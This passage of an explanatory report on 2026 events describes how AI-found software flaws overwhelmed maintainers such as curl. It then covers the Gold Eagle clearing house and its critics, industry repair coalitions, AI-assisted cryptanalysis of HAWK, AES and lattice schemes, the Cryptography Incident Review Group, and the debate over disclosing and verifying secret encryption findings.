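The certificate problem shows why a repair can need someone who knows the project well. Anyone could recover eight of the company's secret keys and might use them to impersonate websites. The Node.js developers made the obvious fix, which was to delete the company from the list of issuers that Node.js trusts. But this would not have protected users who tell Node.js to rely on the operating system's list instead, or who add their own certificates. Gascón therefore wrote a second patch that rejects the eight keys wherever the user's list comes from.

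A maintainer also has to know what the code is supposed to do. One of the 45 reports to curl described correct behaviour as a flaw and recommended a change that would have introduced the weakness the report warned about. Other reports to the project depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and only someone familiar with curl's users can tell that these hardly matter.

Once maintainers accept a flaw, they have to write the fix, look for the same mistake elsewhere, work out which versions are affected and prepare a public notice. At two hours per report, which is quick by curl's standards, just reading and assessing the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent by November would take more than 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

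Anthropic's model credits pay for searching, and the security firms it works with provide people who can confirm flaws, but neither gives a project more maintainers. Anthropic has also agreed to support Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project that helps maintainers process reports, and several industry groups formed in 2026 to share that work.

Curl got extra help by making its bug reports public, as volunteers picked them up and proposed fixes. In the week to 21 November it received only eight new reports, none of them a real security flaw, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. More than 200 people had contributed code during the year, a record for the project, and five newcomers had each made at least ten changes. Many of them used AI tools. Stenberg welcomed this but now spent more of his time reviewing their work. Curl had already limited each contributor to two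 open proposals at once because some people did not seem to understand the changes their AI agents had written.

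## Clearing houses, coalitions and expert review groups set up in 2026

In 2026 the US government and several industry groups set up organisations to sort the software flaws that AI tools were finding and get them fixed, because maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. That November, a group of cryptographers formed another body to assess AI discoveries in the mathematics of encryption, where maintainers cannot fix a weakness with a patch.

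### Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered his administration to create a clearing house for software flaws (Executive Order 14409). A clearing house collects reports from many finders, removes duplicates and passes each flaw to someone who can act on it. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, the order gave the job to the Treasury Secretary, who had to consult other officials, including the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The White House (2026) announced the clearing house, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July and said the system had already begun to collect and rank flaws.

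The White House wants people who find flaws to report them through VINCE, an online system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which also operates CERT/CC. A spokesman for the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that software will check and rank the reports, and CERT/CC will then decide which flaws to raise with the code's owners. The government also plans to tell banks, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure which repairs are most urgent. Gold Eagle coordinates this work but doesn't order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

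Removing duplicate reports could be very useful. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*).

In the earlier example of a project with 1,000 maintainer-hours a year, reading 600 reports left time for 100 fixes. If half of those reports are duplicates and a clearing house removes them all, the maintainers read 300 and have time for 175 fixes. If only a tenth of the reports go through the clearing house, it removes 30, and the maintainers have time for about 107 fixes. The gains would be smaller if maintainers could recognise duplicates quickly.

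### Objections to Gold Eagle

Several experts told Cybersecurity Dive in August that Gold Eagle would probably see only a small share of reports. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote an international standard on disclosing flaws, said that coordinating searches "only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers elsewhere will keep searching whatever they like and reporting directly to maintainers. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought people would turn to Gold Eagle only when a flaw needed national coordination. Companies may also hold back. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, former government security chief Shane Barney named industry participation as one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges.

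Even a small share of the reports could be too many for CERT/CC. Moussouris said CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, and reports could wait weeks or months for a human to read them. In that case, Gold Eagle would move the queue from the maintainers to the government without shortening it.

A single database of unrepaired flaws would also attract criminals and foreign spies, and the government's record on security gives some reason for concern. Moussouris points out on Luta Security's website that keys to CISA's cloud accounts were in a public GitHub repository for six months.

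Critics also objected to putting the Treasury in charge. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which helps explain the choice, but researchers and maintainers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and have no such history with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, said Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, and he wanted the government to rebuild the CISA staff and partnerships that the administration had cut back. He also thought private companies were already doing well without government help. Stamos and Lorenc are not neutral, since Corridor sells AI security for code and Chainguard runs its own coordination project, but Moussouris made several of the same points.

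The most basic objection is that coordination does not add people to do the repairs. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that CISA's list of flaws attackers are already using has more than 1,600 entries, and that federal agencies are missing the deadlines for fixing them (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). This objection is strong where agencies know what to fix but lack the staff. It is weaker for open-source projects, where the person who reads duplicate reports is often the one who would write the patch.

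The experts thought Gold Eagle could help most by telling people what to fix first. The government has intelligence that volunteer maintainers cannot get about which industries hackers are targeting. Lorenc thought the need to weed out false reports was "probably a bit outdated", since companies had become much better at it. The curl results partly support him. Most of the findings from Anthropic's scanner were real but minor, so accurate severity ratings would have helped curl more than a filter for false alarms.

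### The government's reply

In a fact sheet published on 14 August, CISA described Gold Eagle as software that can take in, check and deduplicate AI-generated reports "at scale", and said the agency was helping to run it. The Software Engineering Institute similarly said that automation would do much of the sorting before a report reached CERT/CC.

These replies partly address both the complaint about CISA and the one about capacity. If automation works well, CERT/CC will need fewer analysts for each report. But the White House had said in July that the system would use the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests that CERT/CC is unlikely to get many more analysts. The replies also don't cover how the government will protect the database.

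The July announcement gave no figures for flaws received or repaired. Moussouris advised the Treasury to record a baseline immediately, because otherwise nobody would ever know whether Gold Eagle had helped. For example, the Treasury could measure the time from report to patch for serious flaws, then compare those that went through Gold Eagle with similar ones that finders reported directly. In September, Poireault still described the clearing house as something the programme would produce.

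In August, NIST also asked for ideas on modernising the National Vulnerability Database, an older government system that adds details such as severity to CVE records. In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes meant to rebuild the whole CVE system. Any such change would also affect Gold Eagle.

### The October task force

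On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. Its stated job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, so it works mainly with organisations rather than on individual flaws, as Gold Eagle does. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) reported doubts about whether the task force would have the right expertise and noted that CISA was "nowhere to be seen".

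CISA's absence matters because it had already held AI incident exercises with companies and used the exercises to write a playbook. It also has working relationships with many of the infrastructure operators the task force is supposed to reach. But after the cuts to its staff and partnerships, CISA may have had less to offer than in 2024.

By December, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, led the task force. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice, since Clayton oversees the agency. VandeHei also thinks no other federal agency has the skill and staff both to test the best models by attacking them and to handle an encryption crisis.

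That would address much of the concern about technical expertise, but it would also increase secrecy. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Outsiders cannot tell whether those decisions were sensible. The NSA's two jobs can also conflict, because a flaw that endangers American networks may help it spy on foreign ones. Codebreaking expertise is also little help to a water company that needs advice on which patch to install, which is the kind of work CISA did.

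CISA was not shut out of everything. It helps to run Gold Eagle, and in December it published the government's joint warning about cryptography.

### Industry coalitions for open-source repairs

Industry groups began work on the repair problem before Gold Eagle opened. Poireault lists five projects announced between May and July 2026:

| Project | Founder | Type of organisation | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
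| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Software companies | May |
| Athena | Chainguard | Security company | June |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Non-profit that supports open-source projects | June |
| OSERA | FINOS, part of the Linux Foundation | Forum for financial companies | June |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA | Maker of AI chips and software | July |

Businesses depend on open-source code that they often don't know how to repair. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, told Poireault that banks had contacted the company because they had used powerful AI models to find flaws they were "not equipped to fix". The coalitions are meant to supply the knowledge to fix such flaws, and they plan to use AI for some of the work.

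Lightwell has the largest published sum behind it, $5 billion, which is 50 times the model credits that Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing. The figure doesn't show how much of it will pay people to write fixes. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, said Lightwell's mission was to serve Red Hat's business customers where the package versions they use are at risk. Companies often run old versions of a program that its maintainers no longer support, so a fix to the newest version may not help them. Few volunteers want to adapt fixes to old versions.

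Lightwell would help people who don't pay for it more if Red Hat's engineers also sent their patches to the original projects. If only paying customers receive a patch, other users remain vulnerable, and attackers may be able to find the flaw by studying the patch. However, sending more patches to a project also gives its maintainers more to review, as curl's maintainers found when volunteers with AI tools began to help.

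Five projects and a government clearing house could easily duplicate one another's work. Lorenc said he and the leaders of other efforts hoped to cooperate, and expected "some flowchart" showing whom to tell about a flaw and in what order. Until they agree on one, a bank that finds a serious flaw might report it to its supplier, a coalition and Gold Eagle, and the maintainer could receive the same report three times.

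There is little public evidence yet of how many repairs the coalitions have produced.

### Flaws in mathematics

Cryptography protects data by making an attacker solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a quick method, every product that relies on the problem becomes weaker at the same time. Programmers cannot make the problem hard again, so those products have to move to a system based on different mathematics, which can take years. Many organisations have already begun moving to post-quantum cryptography because large quantum computers could break much of the encryption in use today.

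In July 2026, Anthropic published two AI-assisted attacks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that one significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature system, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Outsiders can check the HAWK result much more easily than the AES result. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the system, so Anthropic could share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovered secret keys, as Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) points out. The AES attack only slightly reduced an impossibly large amount of work, so nobody could run it to the end. A computer can check a formal proof that such an attack works, but a human expert still has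 to confirm that the theorem means what its authors intended.

### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

By late November, rumours were spreading online that an AI company had broken an important form of encryption. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break. On 29 November, 21 specialists from universities and commercial research organisations launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Its members assess advances in codebreaking and advise on how to disclose them, according to Campus Technology's *Academic and Industry Researchers Join Forces to Advise on AI Security* (2026).

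The group was able to publish its first assessment the next day because Anthropic had given several members the findings on 16 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) examines an attack on systems built from lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure. This structure makes the systems faster, but Anthropic had found a way for a quantum computer to exploit it.

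The number of steps in the attack grows roughly as n^(c log n). Here n is the size of each structured component, and c depends on how many components the system has. For large n, this grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n, so the discovery is important in theory. Whether it is any use in practice depends on c. The table below takes an invented value of 16 and logarithms to base 2:

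| n | Steps if the attack takes 2^n | Steps if the attack takes n^(16 log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,600 |
| 2,048 | 2^2,048 | 2^1,936 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,304 |

In this example, the new method becomes faster only after n passes a point between 1,024 and 2,048. NIST's two standards keep n at 256 and add components to increase security, so they stay in the first row. CIRG found that the real attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need.

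CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the strongest settings they can and combine systems that are based on different mathematics. It also asked NIST to approve a wider choice of systems.

CIRG's request to the AI companies may be the most useful part for later collaboration. It asks them to share which systems resisted attack, which attacks they tried and how much effort they put in. Anthropic had reported finding no better classical or quantum attack on mainstream systems that use lattices without the extra structure. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence that those systems are safe.

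When a search finds no weakness, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a system has a certain kind of weakness. If a search would find such a weakness 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%. When a company says it found nothing but gives no details of its search, outsiders cannot tell which of these cases it is closer to.

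### The December disclosures

On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

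Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had told the government. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the lattice papers, so CIRG's assessment does not cover them. They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

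VandeHei reports that the companies had been discussing the subject privately with the government since the summer, as had Google to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This may explain why the two government notices differed. A weakness that still takes a great deal of computing power to exploit does not immediately endanger a shopper, but it is serious for an agency whose secrets must stay safe for decades.

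Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the companies' statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse. But withholding the names makes the repair harder to organise. A company with thousands of systems cannot tell which to move first, so it has to follow the NSA's general advice and treat all its older cryptography as suspect.

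### The reported request for a pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) adds in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the request came before the online rumours began. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. By 8 December the NSA was disputing such reports and saying it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

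One argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei says some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress. Spies cannot steal an attack that an AI company has not found, and every month of delay also gives banks and governments more time to replace weak systems.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that attacking cryptography in tests makes it stronger, and that people trust a system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Slowing legitimate researchers, it argues, would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, and defenders would learn of them later. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances*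 (2026), Goldwasser saw the recent findings as a reason to build defences that are easy to change, not as evidence that current encryption was failing.

The dispute depends largely on how soon someone else would make the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third could too, but they didn't say in their statement whether they had found the *same* weaknesses. Both have some of the most capable models in the world, and a foreign laboratory with weaker ones might need much longer. The companies quoted Goldwasser with approval and have a commercial interest in continuing. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, whose products rely on cryptography, but that is at least as much a reason to want careful testing as to want speed.

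As reported, the request would have let a small team carry on, so some of the testing that Goldwasser values could have continued. Outside cryptographers would have lost more, because only that team and the NSA could have seen the work, which is the opposite of what CIRG had asked for on 30 November.

### Checking findings without the methods

Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) goes through the joint statement sentence by sentence and sorts its claims by whether a reader can check them. Anyone will be able to see in mid-2027 whether the companies finished moving their own systems. But outsiders can't check the claim that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat, or, as long as the dates stay secret, the claim that the companies told the government "promptly".

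The companies could let outsiders check some of this without helping attackers. Anthropic already publishes hashes of its reports on software flaws, and it could do the same for a secret paper on cryptography. Once the paper came out, readers could use the hash to confirm that the paper existed when the hash was published and had not changed since, but not that the mathematics was right.

A company could also prove that an attack works without revealing its method. With a signature system like HAWK, outsiders could create a new key, keep the secret half and ask the company to forge a signature on a message of their choice. Anyone can check the forged signature in moments. This works only for attacks that are practical to run. The company could try a weaker attack on smaller keys, but the results may be a poor guide to full-sized ones, since an attack can be slower at one size and faster at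 another. The company would also have to name the system, which would alert attackers to a weakness there.

So when a weakness is partial, someone trustworthy probably has to read the whole paper. The NSA has the experts to do this, but outsiders may doubt its verdict because some weaknesses help it read foreign messages.

CIRG could offer a more independent check. A few members could read the secret work and publish only whether it is correct, how urgent the danger is and which systems organisations should replace first. CIRG followed roughly this order with the lattice findings, seeing the results two weeks before it published its assessment. Anthropic released those papers, so other experts could test CIRG's judgement, but with secret work the public would have to rely on the reviewers. Adding reviewers makes a mistake less likely but a leak more likely, and reviewers who agree to secrecy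 may find it hard to publish their own research on the same problem.
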